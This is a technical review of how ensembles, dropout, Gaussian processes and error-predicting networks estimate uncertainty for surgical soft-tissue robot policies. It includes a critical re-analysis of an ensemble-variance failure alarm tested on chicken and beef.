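An ensemble of five takes five times as much training as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout was originally a training technique that switches off random units so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally all the units are on once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the random switching on, running the same input through the network $T$ times, and treating the outputs $\hat y_t$ like the answers of an ensemble. With a mean output of $\bar y$, their estimate of the variance is

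$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} I + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat y_t - \bar y)(\hat y_t - \bar y)^\top .$$

The first term represents noise in the data and is the same for every input. The second is the spread of the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

Their mathematical justification assumes dropout before every layer of weights. The method then approximates a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The approximation depends on the network's design. In one test, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements and used them to predict values far beyond the training period. The predictions were wrong in every case. The estimated uncertainty kept growing with distance from the training data in networks with one common type of unit (ReLU), but levelled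 off in networks with another (tanh).

Dropout also tends to produce less varied answers than an ensemble. Fort and colleagues found that dropout's samples stayed close to the predictions of the network they came from, while separately trained networks reached different solutions. In the test with digits and letters, dropout gave highly confident answers for some letters. On ten standard regression problems, the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues generally matched or beat dropout on a score that rewards good uncertainty estimates, though the ensembles' predictions were sometimes slightly less accurate. The dropout figures came from Gal and Ghahramani, who later reported considerably better results after ten times as much training.

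Thompson and colleagues also made a version of DeformerNet with dropout in the last layer only. They tried dropout rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, and drew 100 samples for each prediction. In familiar trials on chicken muscle, this version failed all ten of its trials, while the ensemble succeeded in all 20.

Such high rates can add a lot of noise. Suppose that ten units each contribute 1 mm to a 10 mm movement. With a dropout rate of 50%, each unit contributes either nothing or 2 mm, which keeps its average at 1 mm. The variance of the total is then 10 mm². With the same input and contributions, it would be 3.3 mm² at a rate of 25% and 30 mm² at a rate of 75%. The spread therefore partly reflects the dropout rate that the researchers chose. Training can compensate for some of this effect. Gal and Ghahramani found almost the same uncertainty at rates of 10% and 20% once training had finished.

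However, noise in single samples does not fully explain the failures, because in this example the average of 100 samples at the 50% rate would typically be within about 0.3 mm of the right answer. Thompson and colleagues attribute the failures to dropout during prediction, but training with such high dropout rates may also have damaged the network. Running the same network without dropout would distinguish the two explanations.

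Restricting dropout to the last layer also limits the uncertainty that the spread can measure. The two encoders process the point clouds identically in all 100 passes, so if they represent an unfamiliar flap incorrectly, the error affects every sample.

These trials do not support Thompson and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles give a stronger signal of success or failure than dropout does. Testing whether a measure separates successes from failures requires examples of both, and the dropout policy never succeeded. The trials show that this version of dropout was a bad policy, and the researchers abandoned it and ran all their later trials with the ensemble. A fair comparison of the uncertainty estimates would need two policies that manipulate tissue about equally well.

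### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process measures uncertainty directly from the distance between a new input and the training data. Its designer chooses a covariance function $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the answers for two inputs should be related. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance before any data arrives and $\ell$ is the distance over which answers stay similar. With training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and measurement noise $\sigma_n^2$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

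$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

Here $K$ contains the covariances between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ contains those between the new input and each training input. With a single noise-free training example, the formula reduces to $s^2(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$, where $d$ is the distance to that example. If $\ell$ is 10 mm, the variance is zero at the example, 22% of $s^2$ at 5 mm, 63% at 10 mm and 98% at 20 mm.

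Unlike an ensemble, a Gaussian process is certain to have high uncertainty far from its data. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide test, a Gaussian process also predicted the wrong values, but its uncertainty was large. This guarantee depends on how well the covariance function measures similarity, and for tissue, the designer has to decide what makes two point clouds similar. If the function gave too little weight to the grasp point, for example, two similar flaps would count as the same case even if the gripper held them in different places.

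Gaussian processes also require much more computation as datasets grow. For DeformerNet's 11,566 examples, $K$ would have about 134 million entries. The time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so twice as many would take eight times as long. Approximations are faster but make the uncertainty estimate less exact.

### Networks that predict their own error

A network can also have an extra output for the size of its likely error. It then gives both a prediction $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

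$$L = \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $y$ is the right answer. The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the actual error, and the first penalises one that is needlessly large. If the squared error for some kind of input averages 4 square millimetres, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ is also 4. The formula assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

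This approach captures aleatoric uncertainty, which an ensemble's disagreement can miss. In the earlier example of soft and stiff anchors, the correct gripper travel for identical inputs is 10 mm half the time and 20 mm the other half. Five ordinary networks would all output about 15 mm and hardly disagree. An error-predicting network would also output 15 mm, but with a variance of 25 square millimetres, or a typical error of 5 mm.

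On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted error is no more reliable than the prediction, because the network has to extrapolate both. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore combine the two methods and train an ensemble of networks that each predict their own variance $\sigma_m^2$. For $M$ members with predictions $\mu_m$ and a mean prediction of $\mu_*$, the total variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\right).$$

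The first term is the members' average predicted error, and the term in brackets is their disagreement. If the five members from the earlier example each predicted a variance of 3 square millimetres, the total would be $3 + 2 = 5$.

The networks in DeformerNet's ensemble don't predict variances, so the ensemble measures only how much they disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this simpler method on a curve with 20 noisy data points. They found that the spread of five ordinary networks estimated uncertainty less well than a variance learned by a single network, and that combining the two worked best, especially far from the data.

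### A comparison in surgical force sensing

In *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared an error-predicting network with both dropout and an ensemble. They measured the force at the tip of a catheter-sized instrument. Four optical fibres run along the sensor, each with two gratings whose reflected wavelength shifts slightly when the fibre stretches. A network converts the eight readings into forces along three axes. Fibres can break during surgery, so the network also receives a list of missing readings.

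During training, the researchers hid readings at random. The network made larger errors when it had fewer readings, so it learned to predict larger errors in those cases. They describe this as using a method for modelling noise to represent missing knowledge. It works for broken fibres because the training included simulated breaks, but it may not work for kinds of faults that the training left out.

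The dropout network in this comparison made 30 passes with a dropout rate of 10%, and the ensemble had five members. The table shows how well each method's uncertainty matched its errors, both with all eight readings and with four missing.

| | Error-predicting network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all readings | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation, four missing | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
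| Risk-coverage area, all readings | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | 0.0031 |
| Risk-coverage area, four missing | 0.0046 | 0.0061 | 0.0047 |
| Computing cost per estimate | 1× | 30× | 5× |

The rank correlation would be 1 if more uncertain predictions always had larger errors. The risk-coverage area summarises the error that remains as a user discards more of the uncertain predictions, and lower is better. With all eight readings, the three methods rank their errors about equally well. With four missing, the error-predicting network ranks its errors somewhat better, but its risk-coverage area is almost the same as the ensemble's.

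Sun and colleagues report the typical error (root mean square) only for the error-predicting network. It was 0.0066 newtons with all readings and 0.0126 newtons with four missing. But the risk-coverage area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. With four readings missing, the ensemble and the dropout network had the same rank correlation, but the ensemble had a much smaller area, which suggests that its force estimates were more accurate.

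Neither measure tests calibration, or whether the stated uncertainty has the right size. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.01 newtons and its errors are normally distributed, the true force should lie within 0.01 newtons of the estimate about 68% of the time. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by ten would ruin the calibration but leave every number in the table unchanged. A good ranking may be enough for an alarm, since the threshold can come from past runs, but a surgeon could not read the raw uncertainty value as a margin of error.

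Sun and colleagues also tested their sensor in a live pig and deliberately broke fibre connections while it pressed on the liver. The predicted error rose slightly when two readings were missing and much more when four and then six were. The network receives the list of missing readings as an input, so the rise shows that the network responds to known damage. The rise is weaker evidence that the network would detect unfamiliar tissue.

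The difference in computing time matters for this sensor because it takes 100 readings per second, leaving 10 milliseconds for each estimate. It matters much less for DeformerNet, which makes only a few movements per run. The harder problem in giving DeformerNet an error output would be its training data, which contains no unsuitable grasps or unreachable goals from which it could learn to predict large errors. Researchers would have to simulate such failures first, as Sun and colleagues did with broken fibres.

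## When do models agree and go wrong, or disagree without danger?

An ensemble's disagreement shows how far its members' answers lie from one another, but a surgeon needs to know how far they lie from the right answer. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the two, which later work calls the ambiguity decomposition. If $N$ members give the answers $f_i$, their mean is $\bar f$ and the right answer is $y$, then

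$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. The derivation takes two lines. Split each member's error into two parts, then square and average:

$$\begin{aligned} f_i-y &= (f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y),\\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 + 2(\bar f-y)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f) + (\bar f-y)^2 . \end{aligned}$$

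The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean always add up to zero.

In the earlier example, five members predicted 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm, with a variance of 2 mm². If the true value is 13 mm, the squared error of the mean is 9 mm² and the members' average squared error is 11 mm². If the true value is 10 mm, the mean has no error, but the variance is still 2 mm².

The robot can calculate the variance without knowing $y$, so it can use the variance as an alarm. The members' average squared error can't be smaller than their variance, so strong disagreement proves that the members are, on average, far off. But the robot carries out the mean movement, and the variance doesn't limit the error of the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low disagreement does not imply low error.

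Disagreement among an ensemble's members is useful when the goal is accuracy rather than warning of errors. If two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean, because more of the individual errors cancel out.

The formula also holds for three-dimensional translations, with squared distances in place of squared differences. It does not apply exactly to the rotational measure in the DeformerNet ensemble, because that measure averages angles instead of squared distances.

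### A mistake that all the models share

Suppose the right movement is 20 mm and the five members predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 mm. The variance is only 0.02 mm², while the squared error of the mean is 100 mm². Disagreement accounts for about one five-thousandth of the members' average squared error. An alarm that goes off at a variance of 1 mm² would miss this failure, but it would stop the robot if the predictions ranged from 8 to 12 mm and the right movement was 10 mm.

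Hidden stiffness can make all the models in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer. In the spring example, the gripper has to travel 10 mm if the anchor is soft and 20 mm if it is stiff, and the two flaps can look identical. If the simulator contains only evenly soft tissue, every member learns to predict 10 mm. A real flap with a scarred anchor can then produce an input that closely resembles the training data. The members agree on 10 mm because their training worked, but this flap needs 20 mm.

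The five DeformerNet networks share the same 11,566 training examples, architecture and input point cloud. Training each network on different examples from the same simulator would not help, because every set would still lack stiff anchors. The architecture has no input for force or for how the tissue responded to earlier movements. The point cloud is thinned, so it may miss a narrow band of scar. If the segmentation program mistakes a strip of the neighbouring organ for part of the flap, all five receive the same wrong shape.

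Thach and colleagues report that DeformerNet works reliably on objects whose stiffness was not in its training data. This does not rule out the problem, because stiffness changes the required gripper travel only when it is uneven. The goal shape can also reveal that travel, as it did in the bench trials, but a goal shape computed by a program may not.

Theory also gives a reason to expect confident agreement on wrong answers. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study when separately trained models agree, without reference to surgery or robots. They start from the ambiguity decomposition for two models. If the models have mean squared errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, and the average of their answers has a mean squared error of $\bar E$, then the expected squared difference between them is

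$$D = 2\,(E_1 + E_2 - 2\bar E).$$

Now suppose that both are about as accurate as a network of their size can be, with an error of $R_n$. Two networks side by side, with their outputs averaged, form a network of twice the size. The error of the average therefore cannot be lower than $R_{2n}$, the lowest error for that larger size, and so

$$D \le 4\,(R_n - R_{2n}).$$

If the mean squared error is 100 square millimetres, and doubling the size of the network would reduce it only to 99.99, then $D$ is at most 0.04. The two models are typically wrong by 10 mm but differ from each other by no more than about 0.2 mm. Their agreement shows that a larger network would barely reduce the error, not that their predictions are accurate.

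Missing information creates this kind of plateau. In the earlier case, soft and stiff anchors were equally common and gave identical inputs. No network of any size can get its mean squared error below 25 square millimetres there, so well-trained networks will all predict about 15 mm. The theorem describes averages over inputs like those in training and assumes that training finds nearly the best network of its size, so it does not predict how much networks will disagree on unfamiliar tissue.

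### Several right answers

Models can also disagree strongly when none of them is wrong. Suppose a clamp blocks the way and the gripper can carry the tissue past it on either side. Three models choose +10 mm (right) and two choose −10 mm (left). Their mean is 2 mm and their variance is 96, far higher than in any of the earlier examples, although each model has chosen a good route.

The ambiguity decomposition assumes a single right answer. If only +10 mm counts as right, the models' average squared error is 160, the sum of the mean prediction's squared error (64) and the variance of the predictions (96). But if both routes are acceptable, every model's real error is zero, so strong disagreement no longer guarantees large errors.

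This disagreement is harmless if the robot picks one model and follows it, so an alarm would be false. If the robot instead averages the models' outputs, as the DeformerNet ensemble does, it would move 2 mm to the right and push the tissue almost straight into the clamp. An alarm would then be justified, because none of the models produced that movement.

The predictions of ordinary networks may not show that there are two routes. If 60% of the demonstrations go right and 40% go left, training on squared error makes each of the five networks learn the average, about 2 mm. Their predictions will have almost no variance, but all of them will be wrong because the average follows neither route. DeformerNet's simulated data largely avoids this problem because each example records one movement and the shape it produced. The problem is greater for policies that learn from people, since two surgeons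 may prefer different routes.

Empleo and colleagues therefore used diffusion policies in their suturing simulator. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until a sequence of movements remains. Different random numbers can lead to different valid routes, so the policy does not have to output their average. However, the spread of the outputs becomes harder to interpret. Suppose five such policies have all learned to go right 60% of the time and left 40%. Drawing one movement from each would give a variance of about 77 on average, even though the policies do not differ. Measuring what the policies have failed to learn would require comparing their whole distributions of movements, and a single sample from each is not enough for that.

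Other policies that generate movements from noise raise the same issue. Römer (2026) reports in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* that estimating epistemic uncertainty improves failure detection in such policies. That work concerns general robots that follow written instructions, not surgical robots.

### How well disagreement tracks error

The most direct surgical evidence suggests that an ensemble's variance only weakly distinguishes success from failure. Thompson and colleagues recorded this variance during 30 trials on chicken muscle and compared the successful trials with the failures. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two groups, which would be zero if their distributions were identical, was 0.357 for position and 0.507 for rotation. If both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, their centres would be only about 0.8 and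 1.0 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would then misclassify roughly a third of each group. The overlap could arise because the models make the same mistakes or because variance also depends on the length of the movement, but the trials do not show which.

Success or failure is also a coarse test of whether the variance matches the error, because nobody knows the right movement for a piece of chicken. The right movement is known in simulation, so one could compare the variance with the actual error on each of Thompson and colleagues' 1,285 simulated test examples. Even a perfect match would give no information about mistakes that come from the simulator, since the same simulator produced both the training and test examples.

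Disagreement was a better sign of failure in chemistry laboratory tasks. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15 policies to lift a vial, move it to another instrument, or insert it into a rack. Almost all their results come from simulation. The policies' variance was generally lower in successful runs than in failed ones. An alarm went off when the variance repeatedly crossed a threshold within a short window. The threshold was set so that 90% of the variance values from successful runs fell below it. The researchers evaluated the alarm with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect alarm scores 1, and one that goes off in every run scores 0.67 if half the runs fail. This alarm scored 0.90 for lifting, 0.91 for moving and 0.87 for insertion. These scores come from the best of ten settings,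 so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

Jones and colleagues saw both harmless disagreement and errors without high disagreement in the same experiment. In the lifting and placing tasks, the policies disagreed most during the grasp, even in runs that succeeded. The researchers therefore ignored high variance unless it affected more than two of the arm's seven joints. In the insertion task, a vial sometimes sat slightly wrong in the rack, but the variance never crossed the threshold. This may be because the policies received the vial's position but not its tilt. Once the gripper had let go, their inputs may have been almost the same for a crooked vial as for an upright one. The researchers suggest adding force sensing, which is also the obvious remedy for hidden stiffness.

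Jones and colleagues also averaged their policies' outputs. With ten policies, 55% of insertions succeeded, but with 15 only 42% did. They suspect that the larger ensemble's movements were too small, so the robot ran out of time. Averaging opposite movements, such as +10 mm and −10 mm, would have that effect, but they did not test whether conflicting routes were the cause.

In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026) tested how well different measures of uncertainty picked out failures in outlining the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, on patients' MRI scans. They combined the outlines from three programs and compared the result with one drawn by an expert. They defined failure in two ways, as too little overlap with the expert's outline or as a boundary error of more than 2.5 mm.

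| Measure | Definition of failure | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Too little overlap | 91.7% | 44.2% |
| Variance | Too little overlap | 83% | about 35% |
| Entropy | Boundary error | 88.9% | 40.6% |
| Variance | Boundary error | 55.6% | 28.9% |

Variance missed almost half of the boundary errors, and entropy was the better detector. Entropy here measures how undecided the average prediction is, so it can be high even when the programs agree. If all three programs give a point a 50% chance of belonging to the hippocampus, the variance is zero but the entropy is at its maximum. Entropy still flagged about 35 of every 100 scans, and only about 15 of those 35 were real failures. Some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, because experts use several protocols for where the hippocampus ends.

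Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues warn that the spread of an ensemble does not correspond neatly to epistemic uncertainty. Blur from a patient's movement adds aleatoric noise to the scan. But a blurred scan also differs from the training scans, and models trained differently respond to it differently, so they disagree more. Smoke or blood in front of a surgical camera could likewise raise the variance, and the variance alone would not show whether the robot needs a clearer view or better training.

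### Epistemic calibration

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a standard that disagreement must meet before it can be treated as the size of the error. The paper studies classifiers that choose between two outcomes, and tests them outside surgery. For example, five networks predicting whether a grasp will succeed might give probabilities of 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82% for a certain group of grasps. Written as fractions, these have a variance of 0.0002. If 80% of the grasps succeed, the average squared gap between the predictions and the true rate is also 0.0002. If only half succeed, the average squared gap is 0.0902, and the variance is far too small to reflect the error.

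An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if the two quantities match for every such group. They differ by the squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction, by the ambiguity decomposition, so they match only when the mean is right. Epistemic calibration therefore requires that the members share no systematic mistake. Checking this takes data on what happened, because the variance alone cannot reveal a shared mistake.

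Hoarau also proves that in an epistemically calibrated ensemble, the spread gives no further information about the outcome once the mean is known. Two groups of grasps with a mean prediction of 80% would succeed equally often, even if the networks agreed closely about one group and differed widely about the other. The result does not transfer directly to DeformerNet, because its mean is a movement and not a probability of success.

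In Hoarau's experiments, models with similar accuracy differed widely in epistemic calibration. One simple model was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that fitted its assumptions, but poorly calibrated on photographs that did not. On the artificial data, the uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks was highest in a slightly different region from the one with the largest errors. Monte Carlo dropout did well on the photographs but poorly in the DeformerNet trials. A method's calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on another.

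### Making the members more varied

If members share mistakes because they are too similar, the simplest way to make them differ is to train them on different data. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to learn a simple curve from 200 examples, holding back a different set of 40 from each network. The ensemble's error was no lower than when every network used all the data, and in their other experiments it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Jones and colleagues trained each policy on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, but they did not compare this with training every policy on the full set, so their results do not show whether it helped. The demonstrations were also less varied than their number suggests, because a program had generated all 4,000 from only ten human demonstrations per task. Any situation missing from those ten would probably be missing from every policy's training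 data too.

Another approach is to collect new data where the ensemble's members disagree most. In Krogh and Vedelsby's test, choosing each new example this way produced a clearly more accurate ensemble than choosing at random. For a surgical robot, this could help fill gaps in the training data, such as unfamiliar flap shapes, but it would not find the scarred anchor, because the members agree about it.

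Researchers can also reward the members for differing. In negative correlation learning, member $i$ is trained to minimise

$$(f_i-y)^2 - \lambda\,(f_i-\bar f)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* explains the method in terms of the decomposition: with $\lambda = 1$, the average of this quantity over all members is simply the squared error of the mean. This can make the mean more accurate, but it may make the variance a worse alarm. If the right answer is 10 mm, two members that answer 8 and 12 mm receive no penalty at all, so the ensemble can learn to disagree about tissue it handles perfectly. And if every training example gives 10 mm for a flap that needs 20 mm, the reward for differing does nothing to point the members towards 20.

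Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues combined programs that differed in method as well as training data. Two of the three were neural networks, and the third compared each scan with a library of scans that people had already labelled. The combination was more accurate than any single program, as measured by overlap, and its stated probabilities were at least as well calibrated. But the study did not include an ensemble of copies of one program, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the variety. For surgical robots, a different architecture would help with hidden stiffness only if it also used different information, such as the force on the gripper.

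Training the ensemble's members in different simulators addresses the shared mistake most directly. One member could learn from tissue with soft anchors and another from tissue with stiff ones. For the flap in the spring example, they would answer 10 and 20 mm, with a variance of 25, and the robot would no longer be confidently wrong. But they would give the same two answers for every flap that looks like this one, including the many with soft anchors. An alarm triggered by this disagreement would go off each time, and a surgeon would soon tire of it. The disagreement would be more useful as a reason to make a small test pull before the main movement, since the tissue's response shows which simulator fits. There seems to be no published test of a surgical ensemble whose members learned in different simulators.

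## Does a change in disagreement over time predict failure?

In 30 runs on chicken muscle, Thompson and colleagues found that the raw variance of the DeformerNet ensemble barely distinguished successes from failures, but the change in variance after the robot's first movement was a much stronger signal. They used these runs to set alarm thresholds, then tested the alarm in 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef. They describe the work as the first use of uncertainty estimates with a learned policy for surgical soft tissue. The paper appeared in January 2025, and a robotics workshop accepted it that year.

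### The variance slope at the first step

Before the robot moves, the five networks' proposals have a positional variance $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_0)$. After the first movement, their new proposals have a variance $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1)$. The variance slope at the first step is the difference

$$u_p(1) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_0).$$

The rotational slope is the same difference, computed for the rotational measure. Both slopes can also be computed at every later step, but the alarm uses only the first.

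Both measures tended to fall further in successful runs than in failed ones, so the alarm goes off when the fall is too small, even if the variance has not risen. The positional threshold is −0.310 and the rotational threshold is −0.487.

For example, suppose the positional variance starts at 0.80 in two runs. In the first, it falls to 0.30, so the slope is −0.50, which is below the −0.310 threshold, and the robot continues. In the second, it falls only to 0.65. The slope of −0.15 is above the threshold, so the robot stops and calls for help, although its networks agree better than they did at the start.

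The paper gives no units for these thresholds. They can't be square metres, because a variance of 0.310 square metres would put a typical network's answer more than half a metre from the mean. The thresholds apply only to this ensemble and this program, so anyone who trained another ensemble would have to recalibrate them.

### Why the variance should fall after a good start

A good first movement brings the tissue closer to its goal, so the next movement is shorter. In the earlier example of five members, halving the proposed movements from about 10 to 5 mm lowered the variance from 2 to 0.5 mm². Close to the goal, the current and goal point clouds almost coincide, and all the members should have learned that such a pair needs hardly any movement. If the first movement goes badly, the variance can stay high because the remaining movement is still long or the tissue has taken on an unfamiliar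 shape.

Taking the difference also removes some of the variation between tasks. An easy run with a distant goal can have a larger raw variance than a hopeless run with a nearby one. The slope measures how the variance changes from the start of each run.

The slope can also reveal a mistake that all the members share. In the spring example with the cut anchor, the target overshoots and the policy then proposes to move the gripper back by the full 10 mm. If the members disagree by the same percentages as before, the variance is again 2 mm² and the slope is zero, so the alarm goes off. Two point clouds with a known movement between them contain the tissue's response, so they can show that the anchor is gone, which no single cloud could.

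Given this explanation, the alarm may not need an ensemble. In the same example, the proposed movement stays 10 mm long after the bad start but shrinks to 5 mm after the good one, and a single network could provide that length. Thompson and colleagues compared the slope with raw variance, not with a simple measure of progress like this one, so their results do not show how much the disagreement itself contributes.

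The rotational threshold adds to this doubt. If the angles are in radians, as is usual in such programs, −0.487 corresponds to a fall of 28°. A run could pass only if the members' rotations started at least 28° from their mean on average, which is a lot for networks trained on the same examples. However, the paper's printed formula omits a transpose and so gives roughly twice the planned turn. A fall of 28° would then mean only that the planned turn had shrunk by about 14°. If the program contains the same error, the rotational signal mostly measures progress. The paper does not give enough detail to tell whether it does.

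Disagreement can also fall during a failed run, just as it can during a successful one. If the gripper holds the flap at a poor spot, the tissue near the gripper may reach its goal while the rest does not. The networks may then all output almost no further movement, so the variance falls and the robot stops without an alarm.

### Measuring the separation between successes and failures

Thompson and colleagues compared the signals with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible results, it is

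$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The fraction compares how likely a result is in each group, and the sum averages its logarithm over results from $P$. Suppose the variance falls steeply in 80% of successful runs and in 30% of failed ones. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.53 .$$

Undoing the logarithm gives $e^{0.53} \approx 1.7$, so a result from a successful run is, on geometric average, 1.7 times as likely among successes as among failures. If the two distributions were identical, this ratio would be 1.

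The table gives the divergences from the 30 calibration runs, and the other two columns convert them to more familiar measures. Both conversions assume natural logarithms, and the one in the last column also assumes that the two groups follow normal distributions of equal width.

| Signal | KL divergence | Typical likelihood ratio | Share of each group on the wrong side of a midway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
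| Raw variance, position | 0.357 | 1.4 | 34% |
| Raw variance, rotation | 0.507 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Variance slope, position | 3.107 | 22 | 11% |
| Variance slope, rotation | 4.078 | 59 | 8% |

The improvement is large, but the exact numbers are not very reliable. The KL divergence depends on which group comes first. Swapping the groups in the example changes it from 0.53 to 0.58. It also becomes infinite if a value occurs in the first group but never in the second. This is likely with only 30 runs, so the result depends on how the researchers smoothed the data, which the paper does not describe.

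The comparison may also favour the slope, because the raw variances seem to come from whole runs while the slopes come only from the first step. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the choice of step. Comparing the slope with the raw variance at the first step would separate this effect from the effect of using the slope.

The researchers chose the slope because it separated these 30 runs well. A signal chosen this way usually does somewhat worse on new data, so the 40 test trials are the more important evidence.

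### Results on chicken and beef

In the test trials, a person took over after an alarm and finished the task. The researchers tested three rules on the same 40 trials: the positional threshold alone, the rotational threshold alone, and a combined rule that raises an alarm when either signal falls too little.

| Rule | Tissue | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Successes without an alarm |
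|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Chicken | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| | Beef | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| | **Both** | **19** | **2** | **4** | **15** |
| Rotational | Chicken | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| | Beef | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| | **Both** | **19** | **2** | **8** | **11** |
| Combined | Chicken | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| | Beef | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| | **Both** | **20** | **1** | **9** | **10** |

In these trials, the change in disagreement clearly predicted failure. The positional rule raised alarms in 23 of the 40 runs. It caught 19 of the 21 failures, a miss rate of 9.5%, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 19 successful runs (21.1%). Picking 23 runs at random would catch 12 failures on average, and 19 or more only about once in 100,000 attempts.

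The rotational rule missed as many failures as the positional rule, but its false-alarm rate was 42.1%, even though it had separated the calibration runs better. This reversal is another sign that the KL figures are unstable. The evidence that position is the better signal is not strong either. The counts imply that the rules differed on six of the 19 successful runs. Only the rotational rule raised a false alarm in five of these, and only the positional rule did in the other. If the rules were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

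Compared with the positional rule, the combined rule caught one more failure, on beef, and raised five more false alarms. Its missed-failure rate was 4.8% and its false-alarm rate was 47.4%. The combined rule is the better choice if missing one failure is worse than raising five false alarms.

The researchers kept the chicken thresholds for the beef trials. The positional rule made two errors on beef, compared with four on chicken, so changing the meat did not visibly worsen its performance.

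### What the headline percentages count

Without the alarm, 21 of the 40 runs failed (52.5%). With either single threshold, 2 failed (5%). Thompson and colleagues call this a performance improvement of 47.5% over the previous state of the art. The difference is in percentage points, and it comes from a person completing 19 runs that the robot would have failed, rather than from the learned policy getting better at manipulating tissue.

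With the positional rule, the robot reached the goal alone in 15 runs and the person finished the other 23 successful ones, so the 95% success rate measures the robot and the person together. Calling the person every time would probably have produced a higher success rate.

| Rule | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that needed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask for help | 19 of 40 | 0 |
| Positional threshold | 38 of 40 | 23 |
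| Rotational threshold | 38 of 40 | 27 |
| Combined rule | 39 of 40 | 29 |
| Always ask for help | 40 of 40, if the person always succeeds | 40 |

The assumption in the last row is reasonable because the reported success rates already imply that every handover ended well. Compared with always asking, the positional alarm saved the person 17 runs but resulted in two failures. The alarm's benefit is this saved work, which a success rate does not measure.

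Thompson and colleagues write that the positional threshold still allowed autonomous manipulation in about 78.9% of the trials, but this figure covers only the 19 trials that needed no help, of which 15 ran without an alarm. Across all 40 trials, the robot finished without an alarm in 17 (42.5%), and two of those 17 failed. For the rotational and combined rules, the paper gives 57.9% and 52.6%, while the shares of all trials without an alarm were 32.5% and 27.5%.

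### How much 40 trials can establish

A missed-failure rate of 2 in 21 is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{21}{k}p^k(1-p)^{21-k} = 0.025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.304 .$$

The lower end, about 0.012, is the miss rate at which two or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The alarm might miss as few as one failure in 85 or as many as almost one in three. For the false-alarm rate of 4 in 19, the interval runs from 6% to 46%. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses fewer than 5% of failures, it would have to catch 59 failures in a row.

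Thompson and colleagues report the rates without such intervals. This omission is common, and *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) lists missing uncertainty reporting among the field's pitfalls. The intervals assume that the trials are independent. If several trials used the same piece of meat or nearly the same goal, the 40 trials provide less information than 40 independent trials would.

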